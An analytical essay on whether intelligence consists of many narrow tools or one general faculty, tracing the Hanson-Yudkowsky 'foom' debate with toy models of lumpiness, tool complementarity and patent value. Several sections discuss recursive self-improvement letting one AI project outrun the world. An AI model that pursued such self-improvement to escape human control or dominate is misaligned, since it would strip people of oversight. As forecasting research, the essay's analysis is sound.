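# Is intelligence many narrow tools or one general faculty, and what does each view predict about progress?

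## What do the two views of intelligence claim?

According to the tools view, intelligence consists mainly of many mental tools, or modules, each suited to one limited kind of subtask. According to the general-faculty view, a single capacity, or a handful of simple principles, accounts for most of what a mind can do in any field. Psychologists have argued over versions of the question for more than a century. Its best-known recent form comes from a debate about artificial intelligence between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that began in 2008 on their shared blog. They cared about the answer because the tools view seems to imply that progress will come from many small gains spread over many firms and laboratories, while the general-faculty view seems to imply that it will come from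 one discovery that raises ability at nearly everything.

If intelligence is many narrow tools, someone cooking dinner for six from a recipe that serves four, with one guest who can't eat wheat, relies on several separate processes. The cook uses vision to find the onion on a cluttered counter and a different process to guide the knife. The cook also uses arithmetic to scale 300 grams up to 450, memory to recall that the guest can't eat wheat, a sense of timing to start the rice before the fish, and some social instinct to avoid making a fuss about the wheat. Most of these processes are also used for tasks other than cooking.

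A believer in a general faculty would instead say that the cook has a goal, predicts the results of various actions, picks the one that leads closest to the goal, and adjusts when the sauce splits. The cook could have used the same ability to do a tax return or solve a chess problem. What the cook knows about onions and wheat is information that this ability uses.

Both views can accurately describe how a cook makes the same dinner, but they differ on what would make the cook better. If intelligence is mostly a set of narrow tools, better arithmetic doesn't improve knife work, and becoming a much better cook takes many separate improvements. If it is mostly one general faculty, a single change to that faculty can improve the cook's dinners, tax returns and chess together.

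### Hanson's two claims

Hanson stated the tools view most compactly in a 2014 blog post, *Irreducible Detail*. Most of the post discusses five subjects other than minds, each with good general theories which imply that the details will stay hard to predict. Thermodynamics describes the gross behaviour of a physical system but implies that exact information about its state is very hard to get. Finance theory describes the overall spread of returns and implies that hardly anyone can foresee the return on a given asset, since that ability would be worth a fortune. Codebreakers know many specific things about codes and their weaknesses, but no general method breaks all codes. The other two subjects are innovation and ecosystems.

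Hanson then adds intelligence as a sixth entry. Brains are smart, he writes, mainly because they contain many powerful "not-fully-general modules" and bring many of them to bear on each task. These modules often work in our universe, though they wouldn't work in every possible one. Ordinary software gets smart the same way. Architecture, the overall design that organises the modules, makes some difference, but usually a small one compared with having more and better modules. For competing software firms, most ways of finding or improving a module cost more than they would earn.

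The list of five is weaker support than it looks because, as a reader commented on the post, it mixes two kinds of difficulty. Some systems have a fixed limit on how well anyone can predict them. Others adapt, so a successful theory changes the system and makes it unpredictable again. Markets and codes are hard largely because other people are working against the predictor, and it's not obvious that either kind of difficulty applies to most of what a mind does. A cook judging an onion, for example, has no opponent. So the case for the sixth entry has to rest on evidence from brains and software themselves.

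Hanson also claimed that most tools are specific and that most of the total value of tools lies in the specific ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he said this holds in industry, in schooling, inside companies and between nations, and he saw no reason for intelligence to differ.

Hanson moves from one claim to the other, but either could be true without the other. A mind might run on a single simple learning process and still get most of its usefulness from thousands of specific skills it has learned. Or it might consist of thousands of modules, one of which, perhaps language, provides most of its usefulness. What companies pay for is therefore only weak direct evidence of how brains work.

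Hanson acknowledges where his inference could fail. Someone might hold that past discoveries about intelligence were small only because nobody has hit the "mother lode" yet. Hanson thinks this amounts to believing that intelligence is simple, and he judges simplicity by the number of pieces. A thing with 100,000 pieces isn't simple, while a thing with ten could be, but then each piece has to be big. He guesses that people believe intelligence is simple because they think of the mathematician John von Neumann and assume he had about five things that were better than everyone else's, when he might have had 100,000. This may be true of some of Hanson's opponents, but it isn't evidence of how many von Neumann had.

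Hanson's version of the tools view holds that the mind uses many modules on each task and that each module is useful for many tasks. An ordinary toolbox works the same way. It holds a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, not a separate tool for making each kind of furniture. Anyone building a wardrobe uses most of the box, and the saw is used for nearly every other piece of furniture too. A common objection is that people can do organic chemistry and heart surgery, which natural selection never prepared them for, so the mind can't consist of separate modules. This misreads the view, which doesn't require a module specifically for chemistry or surgery.

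When two tasks share tools, practice at one can help with the other even if no general faculty exists. Psychologists call this effect transfer. Defenders of the tools view can explain a fair amount of transfer by supposing that the tasks have tools in common. Unless they say beforehand which tasks share which tools, they can explain almost any amount of it, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

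### Yudkowsky's general capacity

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the power to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering of preferences, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered the board toward winning positions. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue and from animals with one great skill. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes people from natural selection, which also solves all sorts of problems, but very slowly.

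Defining intelligence doesn't tell us how many parts it has. Yudkowsky compares himself to someone asked to define fire before anyone understood it, who would do better to point at the hot orange stuff than to define it as the release of phlogiston.

For Yudkowsky, generality depends on how many kinds of problem a mind can represent well, and it comes in degrees. An immortal person who cannot grasp linear algebra could, with endless paper tape and patience, simulate by hand a machine that simulates von Neumann, and still not understand linear algebra. The person can in principle compute anything but lacks a suitable way to represent the subject. Yudkowsky credits humans with "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and expects that a machine able to rewrite its own code could go further by composing new representations for whatever problem it met.

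Yudkowsky's substantive claim is that designing better minds yields larger gains than making minds bigger or faster, which in turn yields larger gains than adding more minds. He compares humans with other apes to argue that fairly modest changes to a brain's algorithms can have enormous effects, and describes human intelligence as icing on a chimpanzee cake. In his scenarios, a basic breakthrough might let an AI understand and redesign more of its own workings, after which its ability would rise in many fields at once. He doesn't say what the breakthrough would be. His argument doesn't require it to be one neat equation, only to be small relative to the gains it produces.

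This is compatible with a mind that has modules. The reference article *general intelligence* describes a central capability that lets humans learn many fields without an instinct for each. It also attributes people's poor programming partly to their reliance on visual and auditory cortices adapted to life on the savanna. On this account, an AI that gave itself special algorithms for programming would program better. A general faculty would then improve by building a narrow tool, so the two views don't clearly conflict here.

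Making a mind more general might also take more effort than it's worth. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, illustrates this with invented numbers. It scores minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get overall power, which favors balanced minds. It then supposes that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is still the most powerful. Combining specialists doesn't necessarily help either. If a (100, 5, 5) mind and a (5, 100, 5) mind interfere with each other and together score only (21, 21, 5), their combined power is 2,205, less than either had alone.

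The example shows that a sceptic has to assume that balanced ability takes a lot of resources and that specialists combine badly, but it gives no reason to think either is true of real minds. One reader countered the sceptic by pointing out that humans moved into hundreds or thousands of specialities, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any creature specialised for those jobs. Another suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which is not especially clever itself but generates specialised modules for particular fields.

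### A learner that makes its own tools

That suggestion complicates the choice between one faculty and many tools, because there are at least three ways to build a mind that handles many kinds of problems.

Intelligence could have a simple core, a single process that works directly on everything, so that improving it raises performance in every field. It could be an ensemble of special-purpose processes, with some means of choosing among them and combining them. An ensemble can be very capable, but it will fail on a problem too far from anything its processes cover. Or intelligence could be a general learner, a fairly simple process that builds special-purpose processes as they are needed, such as one for chess, another for Go, and another for reading X-rays.

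From the outside, a general learner with years of experience looks much like an ensemble of narrow tools. Its chess skill is specific to chess, because much of that skill is knowledge about particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help even in a game as similar as Go. Anyone who examined the learner's mind and counted its parts would correctly report many narrow tools. A simple core would need some of this knowledge too, so the boundaries between the views are less sharp than the labels suggest.

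But the tools would all come from one learning process. Improving that process would make everything the mind learns afterwards easier to learn, while improving the chess tool would only improve chess. The gain would show up first as faster learning of new subjects, and existing skills might not improve at all.

Evidence that a mind contains many tools therefore counts against a simple core, but not against a general learner. Codebreaking, Hanson's example, may well take a lot of specific knowledge about each code, but it doesn't follow that a person needs a new faculty to learn each one. Hanson sums up his case with the phrase "many expensive parts", in which "expensive" matters more than "many". The number of tools matters a great deal to progress if each one takes its own long and difficult search, whatever does the searching, but it doesn't slow progress if a learner can produce tools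 easily.

People seem to fall between the general learner and the ensemble. They can learn trades that none of their ancestors practised, but this takes years, including schooling, and they struggle when a subject doesn't draw on abilities they already have.

Hanson accepts that some simple tools are widely useful, such as sorting a list or linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and he expects people to find more. But he denies that a few such tools, simply combined, will ever be enough for the range of tasks in a whole economy. In his experience of software, most real problems need combinations so complicated that managing the complexity becomes the main job.

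### Why they argued about foom

The debate began over a forecast of "foom," a scenario in which one small AI project rapidly outgrows the abilities of the rest of the world. The theory of intelligence came in later to support the forecast. Hanson thought foom was possible, but that Yudkowsky and others rated its probability far too high.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts that begin in November 2008 with an imaginary company named UberTool. The company owns a set of tools that can improve one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public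 a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing for the first time. Engelbart was right about a great deal, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had scattered without coming close to displacing anybody. Hanson argued that, besides a few key ideas, a tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky argued that recursion would let a single AI succeed where Engelbart's team failed. The mouse didn't improve Engelbart's brain, but an AI that finds a better design for minds can apply it to itself, then use its improved mind to search for the next one. In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron leads. In the analogy, improvements take the place of neutrons. If *k* is one half, a first improvement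 worth 1 unit leads to further gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the total never passes 2. If *k* stays above 1, even slightly, each round of gains is bigger than the last. Enrico Fermi's pile of December 1942 ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the analogy is not an argument about minds.

The number of tools affects whether a small project can get above 1 on its own, because its AI has to find improvements that help with most of what further improvement requires. A compact general faculty would give the AI one thing to improve. If ability is instead spread over thousands of costly modules, the project has to do alone the work of whole industries. *Irreducible Detail* gives this as Hanson's main reason for doubting foom.

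Hanson calls the underlying variable lumpiness, meaning how far total progress or value is concentrated in a few large steps instead of many small ones. For example, an engine's progress is lumpy if a single redesign makes it ten times as good as the first model, but not if it gets there through two hundred improvements of a little over 1 per cent each. In 2008 he listed "lumpy design" among some fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The list also included shared standards and information leaks, which narrow the lead. A huge discovery is lumpy, but if it leaks within a week, it leaves no project far in front. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about the factors on the list and added recursion and a few more.

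Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about architecture. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that modified its own methods. He concluded that architecture was overrated and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he turned to Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found this reasoning plausible. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life, and that EURISKO had lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, lists Cyc's prospects among the relatively easy predictions, and capable AI has not come from hand-entered facts. This supports Yudkowsky's view of Lenat's method, but it less clearly counts against the idea that a mind needs an enormous stock of knowledge, however it acquires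 it.

The same review warns that people's memories of the debate have drifted from what the two men wrote. It is easy to forget, for example, that Hanson also expected rapid growth. He predicted that an economy run by machine minds could double in size every month to every year, but he disputed that one project would bring this about alone. Yudkowsky called this question of locality a key component of their disagreement, and listed what would favour a lone winner: few leading projects, a lot of secrecy, designs so different that AIs can't trade improvements, and a basic algorithmic discovery that nobody else has. He leaned toward a lone winner mostly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else. If the returns were more modest, a general faculty could exist and somebody could find it, but the discovery could still spread through the world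 economy before its finder got very far ahead.

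## Why would many small tools mean steady progress?

Hanson argues that a mind made of many tools would improve steadily because most innovations add very little to its total ability. That total is roughly the sum of its tools' values, and an innovation improves one tool by some percentage. Most tools are small compared with the total, so improving one usually makes little difference. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that even a big improvement to a big tool is only a small part of the whole. He gave no formula or figures, but both are easy to supply.

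Suppose a mind's ability is *T*, the sum of the values of its *n* tools, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on up to *v*ₙ. Improving tool *i* by a fraction *p* raises the total by a fraction *p* × *v*ᵢ / *T*. With 10,000 tools of equal value, doubling one of them adds 0.01 per cent, and making one a hundred times as good adds just under 1 per cent. Doubling the mind's ability by doubling tools would require doubling all 10,000.

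Progress in small steps can still be fast. If 10,000 teams each double a different tool this year, the total doubles. Having many tools limits how much any one improvement adds, but not how quickly improvements arrive. Hanson can therefore expect both small steps and an economy that doubles every few months.

### Unequal tools

Real tools differ in value, and Hanson expects their values to follow a power law, with many small tools and a few large ones. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest tool is worth 1, the share of tools worth more than *x* is *x*^(−α), where the tail index α sets how quickly large tools become rare. One tool in 1,000 is worth more than 100 when α is 1.5, compared with one in ten when α is 0.5.

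With 10,000 tools and an index of 1.5, the average tool is worth 3 and the total is about 30,000. On average, one tool will be worth more than 464. Doubling the value of a tool that size adds roughly 1.5 per cent to the total, which is still modest, though it is 150 times the gain when all tools are worth the same.

At an index of 0.5, on average one tool will be worth more than 100 million. The largest tool usually makes up more than half of the total, so doubling it usually raises the mind's ability by more than half. Doubling a typical tool, worth about 4, has almost no effect.

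Both of these minds have 10,000 tools, so having many tools isn't enough to support Hanson's conclusion. Large tools must also be rare enough, and only data on real tools and innovations can show whether they are. Hanson claims they are when he says that most of the value lies in the more specific tools. That claim holds at an index of 1.5, where the most valuable 100 tools account for a little over a fifth of the total, but fails badly at 0.5.

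This also clears up a puzzle in *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on Hanson's use of the word. Hanson says citations to research papers aren't very lumpy, although a few papers get far more than the rest. The entry asks whether power laws are lumpy by definition, and how uneven a distribution has to be before the word applies. A power law can be lumpy or not, depending on its index. The useful measure is the largest items' share of the total.

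The tail also affects the chance of finding the "mother lode" that Hanson's opponents hope for, a discovery worth more than everything before it. If the same mind has 10,000 tools and acquires 10,000 more from the same distribution, the chance that at least one new tool will outweigh the whole original collection is about one in 500 at an index of 1.5, and about 40 per cent at 0.5. Finding only small tools so far is some evidence for the higher index, but a limited search is likely to miss a rare large tool.

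Hanson has a separate reason to expect broadly capable systems to improve steadily. In a 2016 post about the software behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, he argued that a single innovation can transform one firm's product but makes much less difference to a nation, which combines the work of many firms. He thinks AGI would be as broad as a nation, while a program that plays the board game Go is only as broad as a product. If so, a large jump at Go is weak evidence that AGI will arrive in one.

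The statistics of averaging support Hanson. Suppose each tool's yearly improvement varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The yearly growth of a product with ten equal tools will then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and that of a nation with 10,000 will have one of 0.2. But this only works if the tools vary independently and none of them dominates. Hanson recognises this, and in the same post he describes the case for foom as a claim that small teams can find much more general and lumpy innovations than past software has shown, perhaps because they rely more on mathematics and basic theory. He saw no evidence for this, and asked anyone who did to assemble a dataset of software projects that shows it.

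### What lumpiness does to dates

The size of the steps also affects how much warning people get. Hanson gives an example in which the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends entirely on a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance of getting it is 0.5 per cent next year, about 2.5 per cent within five years and about 39 per cent within a century. Hanson agrees that 0.5 per cent a year is high enough to justify preparing now.

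If the same 200 years are split into 100 equal steps that must come one after another, each step has an average wait of two years. Some steps will take six months and others five years, but the differences mostly cancel out. The standard deviation is two years for one step and 2 × √100, or 20 years, for the sum. The date is therefore uncertain by about 10 per cent either way, which matches Hanson's remark that without lumps it will take "10% less or 10% more". The chance of finishing within the first century drops from 39 per cent to less than one in a million.

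Hanson then assumes that people know how far the field has come. If it is halfway and the first 50 steps took a century, the remaining 50 should take about another century, give or take 14 years. The chance of finishing in the next five years is then negligible. By contrast, someone who spreads the probability evenly over 200 years would put that chance at 2.5 per cent. Hanson therefore argues that if the average wait is long and the steps are small, people can watch for signs and prepare later.

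The word "halfway" is the weak part of this argument, because nobody has a list of the steps. A field that has taken 50 steps out of 100 may look the same from the inside as one that has taken 50 out of 55. Hanson concedes that even when every step is small, the finish date is fairly random for people who have no idea how close they are. He relied on experienced researchers, who in his view know which problems remain and who in 2019 did not think they were close, but their judgement could only be as good as their list of those problems.

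A field that has completed half the steps may also be far from halfway in time. If the number of completed steps doubles every ten years, the second half will take ten years, however long the first half took. Hanson allows for this by saying that the past is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, which they don't when research effort is growing rapidly.

### When a job needs twenty tools at once

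Adding up the values of tools makes sense if each is useful alone. *Irreducible Detail*, however, describes a brain that uses many modules for each task. If a task needs many modules, the value of any one of them depends on whether the others are there. For example, if a cook can do everything except tell when chicken is safe to eat, the cook's other skills lose much of their value for making a chicken dinner.

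Suppose every job needs 20 tools, drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, and inventors find the tools in random order. When they have found a fraction *f* of the pool, the chance that a given job has all its tools is about *f*²⁰. At *f* = 0.5 this is roughly one in a million. At 0.9 it is 12 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 82 per cent.

If inventors find 100 tools a year, they need a century to find them all. After 80 years they can automate barely 1 per cent of jobs, and in the last ten years they automate 88 per cent, even though the rate of discovery never changes. Someone who counted tools would have seen the surge coming decades before it showed up in the number of automated jobs.

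| Share of tools found | Jobs that need 5 tools | Jobs that need 20 tools | Jobs that need 200 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | practically none |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | practically none |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | practically none |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 13% |

The more tools a job needs, the later and steeper the surge. A stronger version of the tools view, in which each task draws on hundreds of modules, therefore implies less steady progress than a weaker one. But no single tool causes a leap. When nearly all the tools exist, each new one makes about 0.2 per cent of 20-tool jobs possible, which is 20 times its share of the pool but still a small step. Progress can therefore come in small steps without a steady rise in what machines can do.

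*Lumpiness* distinguishes the same two possibilities. Many small insights might each make an AI a little better, or most might make no visible difference until one supplies a missing part and the AI suddenly improves a lot. A reader of a 2018 post by Hanson used the first atomic bomb as an example. It needed many improvements, and none alone produced a working bomb or increased the maximum yield. Together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

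Hanson allows for some of this in *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that there may be thresholds at which a machine has enough tools to do a certain job well, and that a few tools may matter more than the rest, but he otherwise expects relatively continuous progress. He suggests that early humans passed such a threshold when they had collected enough tools to copy each other's behaviour reliably. If improving AI is itself a job that needs many tools, the threshold for that job matters far more than the threshold for a job like bookkeeping.

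The same post seems to give a reason to expect a milder surge. Hanson compares the brain to a single-celled organism, which makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. The surplus lets it produce the same chemical result by many routes, so evolution can alter one route without killing the cell. A brain with an extra-large set of tools could likewise do most tasks in many ways, and a simple search could find combinations that work, so a missing tool would matter less.

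If each job can be done in several ways, the surge comes earlier but is just as abrupt. Suppose any one of 50 different sets of 20 tools is enough to do a job, and the sets don't overlap. If inventors have found a share *f* of the tools, machines can do a share 1 − (1 − *f*²⁰)⁵⁰ of the jobs. That share rises from 4 per cent when inventors have found 70 per cent of the tools to 44 per cent at 80 per cent and over 99 per cent at 90 per cent.

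Differences between jobs do make the rise more gradual. If some jobs need three tools and others need 300, tools can do the easy jobs early and the hard ones late, so the total rises over a longer period. Inventors also look for tools that many jobs use, or that would complete the set a valuable job needs, rather than searching at random, so useful combinations appear sooner than the formula implies.

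People can also supply the tools a machine lacks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review of arguments for sudden jumps, makes this point in response to the idea that a machine must match a person at everything to be useful. Drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. A machine with 18 of the 20 tools for a job can work with a person who supplies the other two.

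How much this helps depends on what is scarce. If a machine can do ten of a job's 20 equal parts almost instantly, a person using it finishes twice as many jobs in a day. At 18 parts the person finishes ten times as many, and at 19 parts twenty times. When the machine can do all 20, the person is no longer needed and output depends only on how many machines there are. So human help makes the early tools valuable, but automating the last part can still bring a large gain. AI Impacts accepts a version of this limit, noting that if a computer is fast but can't drive safely, there is no way to give its speed to a human driver.

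Even where a threshold exists, crossing it may not make anyone suddenly rich. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who can only reach 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that threshold. Bullet speed would then jump, but value for money would not. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it. This is a good argument about profits, but it is less reassuring about the harm a sudden jump in capability could do. It also only works if investors know roughly where the threshold is.

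Complementary tools can also smooth progress. Hanson says that big ideas usually need many small matching insights before they work well, so their benefits arrive gradually. Suppose a new engine design will eventually be worth 100 units, but only 20 come at once and the rest come from 80 later refinements worth 1 each. Progress is then much less lumpy than if all 100 came at once. Complements smooth progress when an incomplete set is already useful, as a rough engine is, and bunch it up when the set does nothing until it is nearly complete, as with an atomic bomb.

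### One cause behind many tools

Hanson's arithmetic also rests on the assumption that innovations affect one tool at a time, but some changes affect all of them. If every tool runs on the same hardware or comes from the same learning process, total ability looks more like *A* × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ), where *A* is the common factor. Doubling *A* doubles the total, however many tools there are.

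Computer hardware is the obvious example of something that could improve many tools at once. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson says that hardware seems to drive most innovation in software, because good ideas are available but programmers usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to run them. This undermines the assumption that thousands of tools improve independently.

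If every step depends on hardware, the finish date is also less predictable. With 100 steps averaging two years each, chance alone shifts the finish by about 20 years. But if cheaper hardware doubles the pace of every step, the wait falls from 200 years to 100, and if hardware stalls and halves the pace, the wait grows to 400. Splitting the work into more steps doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because all the steps speed up or slow down together.

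Still, a common cause needn't produce a sudden jump in progress or put one developer ahead. Hardware has mostly improved gradually, and chip makers sell to everyone. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. A sudden gain would need something new that made hardware more useful, such as a better algorithm.

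Hanson doubts that hardware alone is enough. He points out that ordinary programs spend most of their time on a few lines of code. A program of 100,000 lines might spend 90 per cent of its time on 100 of them. A brain runs its parts in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90 per cent of its volume. Someone who copied that 90 per cent would reproduce what the brain does most of the time but lack nearly all the parts it needs for unusual situations, and faster hardware would not supply those parts.

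A general learner might be able to learn the missing parts. Hanson told AI Impacts that machine learning gives people more hope than older kinds of AI because a learning algorithm might find the right system without anyone having to write it. He thought its success would depend on how simple that system is and how close existing learning methods were to finding it. He guessed that evolution found its stock of special-purpose code through a very long search, and that no easy algorithm would find that code outside the environment in which it evolved.

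Hanson had gone further in 2014. He argued that a project could become much better at learning in general only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. If so, the common factor *A* is itself a sum over many parts, and the original arithmetic applies to it too.

Hanson's main objection to foom is that innovating well across a wide range of tasks probably takes thousands of good modules, so a project that outpaced everyone else would need much better versions of that many modules. He thinks that is far more than a project the size of the ones that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. He compares expecting foom to hearing, in the year 1000, that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and imagining a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

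Hanson doesn't think feedback would let one project get ahead of everyone else. Better software may help people write still better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much, the project gains little advantage. A project can keep its improvements to itself, but then it gives up the money it could have made by selling them.

One reply builds on Yudkowsky's argument from recursion. If an AI can improve itself enough to make modules with little effort, the project only has to invent something that makes modules, instead of inventing thousands of them by hand.

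Suppose a team needs a year to make a module, and the project has 100 teams while the rest of the world has 10,000. To keep up with everyone else, the project would have to make its teams a hundred times as productive. Better versions of a few modules wouldn't do that, but a program that let a team make a module in a hundredth of the time would do it in one step. The project would still have as many modules to make, but their number would no longer prevent it from keeping up.

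The project might lose its lead if this program leaks. After a year with the program, the project has made as many new modules as the rest of the world combined, but with a leaked copy the other 10,000 teams would need less than four days to make that many again. The project stays ahead only if it has used its year to build an even better module-maker, and then used that one to build the next. So Yudkowsky's reply works only if one project can build a module-maker that outsiders can't quickly copy and that keeps improving itself. Hanson would say that making modules across a whole economy is as broad a job as any, and needs thousands of modules of its own.

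Yudkowsky grants that sharing can cancel a lead. The country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead, he says, because knowledge crosses borders. At the time, China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. But he still expects large enough returns to outweigh sharing. He illustrates this with a deliberately extreme case that he himself finds implausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, before any rival is likely to find the same trick.

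Self-improvement makes it harder to say how large a step is. In a discussion among readers of Overcoming Bias, one commenter expected some small advance in AI to reinforce itself until it became the largest advance ever. An improvement that raises a system's growth from 5 to 6 per cent a year leaves it only about 1 per cent better after one year than it would otherwise have been, but about 60 per cent better after fifty, so anyone who measured the step when it happened would call it small. The main difficulty with the commenter's prediction, also mentioned in the discussion, is that the self-reinforcing improvements seen so far had small effects.

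AI Impacts is sceptical for a similar reason. Positive feedback loops are common, and very few have moved fast and far enough to dominate the world. Yudkowsky describes how one could fizzle out. If each further gain in performance takes ten times as much computing, an AI that reinvests its gains gets less from each round and soon levels off. Whether this happens depends on how quickly good improvements become harder to find and how much each one helps find the next, so the number of tools doesn't settle it.

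Architecture could also be a common factor, since it affects how all the parts work together. Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years and never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He thought the good systems were good because somebody had put a lot of work into the details, rather than because of their overall design. He proposed an experiment in which people build systems with different architectures and different amounts of work, then measure how much each factor contributes. If the best architecture gives 10 per cent more, it is worth having but won't much change when AI arrives. If it gives a factor of 100, the team that finds it could suddenly be far ahead.

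### What each view predicts

The general-faculty view also doesn't settle how fast progress will be, because a simple faculty could still take many steps to find. AI Impacts notes that people have invented plenty of simple things, yet large jumps remain rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) later examined 37 technological trends and found ten jumps that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress. Anyone who expects one algorithm to cause a jump needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, or that simple inventions cause jumps more often than the record shows.

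Transfer is easier to test than foom, and we can use the toy economy to estimate roughly how much to expect. If each job uses 20 tools from a pool of 10,000, improving one tool helps 0.2 per cent of jobs, and two random jobs will rarely share a tool. With only 100 tools in the pool, the same improvement helps 20 per cent of jobs, and two random jobs share four tools on average. So if the pool is small enough, the tools view starts to resemble the general-faculty view.

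The table sets out the usual form of each view, with a separate column for a general learner because its predictions differ from both.

| | Tools view | General-faculty view | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step size** | Mostly small, provided that no tool makes up much of the total. Finished jobs may still arrive in a surge. | A few large steps, if the faculty takes few discoveries to find. | Large steps when the learning process improves, and small ones as it acquires each skill. |
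| **Transfer** | Limited to tasks that share the improved tool. | Broad and immediate. | New subjects become easier to learn. Existing skills may not change until the system trains again. |
| **Lead of one project** | Small, because no team can make thousands of better modules alone. | Large if the discovery stays secret or its gains compound before others copy it. | Depends on how soon others copy the learner and how much hardware and data they have. |
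| **Effect of architecture** | Perhaps 10 per cent between reasonable designs. | Possibly a factor of 10 or 100. | Large for the design of the learner, small for any one skill. |
| **Warning time** | Long if people know how many tools are missing. Much shorter if they only watch for finished jobs. | Short, with some chance of a breakthrough in any year. | Some, because faster learning of new subjects shows up before broad competence does. |

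## Do narrow tools carry most of the practical value?

Hanson's case for steady progress depends on most of the value of tools lying in the specific ones. He told AI Impacts that his evidence for this comes from schools, jobs, companies and nations. He extends it to minds because he sees no reason intelligence should be different.

Hanson suspects that people assume intelligence is simple because they think of it as whatever the best academics have. Academics like to boil a field down to a few powerful ideas, such as the principle of utility in ethics or the basic theory of quantum mechanics. He says that anyone who looks at how firms, nations or organisms compete will see lots of little things instead.

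This argument conflates whether a few tools hold most of the value with whether the valuable tools are general. A successful drug may earn more than fifty other drugs combined and still treat only one disease, so a drug company can owe most of its profit to a handful of narrow products. Value can also be spread thinly over general tools such as tape, string and glue, which are useful in nearly every trade, with none of them worth very much.

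### Do a few innovations hold most of the value?

Hanson reads the research on innovation as showing mostly small improvements, with a bigger one now and then. In his example, the best available railway locomotive has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, whether measured by speed or energy efficiency, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain.

Studies of what innovations earn, however, suggest that a small share of them brings in much of the total. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) compared returns within several samples of innovations. The top tenth of each sample accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of its total returns. A related paper by Scherer covers eight samples and counts profits, royalties or market value, depending on the sample. Two of the eight are sets of new drugs sold in the United States,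 98 from the 1970s and 66 from the early 1980s.

Patents are similarly unequal in value. In 1986 the economist Ariel Pakes estimated what patents were worth in three European countries, and *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives the shares he found. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Country | Top tenth of patents | Next 40% | Bottom half |
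|---|---|---|---|
| France | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Germany | 47% | 45% | 7% |

Most patents are worth very little, as Hanson says, and even together the least valuable half of French patents held less than 2 per cent of the value. Patents therefore support "lots of little things" if it means that most innovations are small, but contradict it if it means that small innovations supply most of the value.

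Still, in a country with a million patents, the top tenth contains 100,000, and none of those has to matter much individually. Hanson could accept that most of the value comes from 100,000 medium-sized inventions and keep his argument about small steps, though that argument would be harder to defend if most of the value came from only a hundred.

The top tenth's share of the value can't settle this, because two curves can give the top tenth the same share but differ greatly at the very top. In France, the top tenth of patents hold 69 per cent of the value. A power law that matches this figure gives the best hundred patents out of a million roughly 20 per cent. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, can also match it, but gives the best hundred less than 3 per cent. The lognormal is closer for the bottom half of French patents. Pakes found that they hold 2 per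 cent of the value, while the lognormal predicts 4 per cent and the power law 11.

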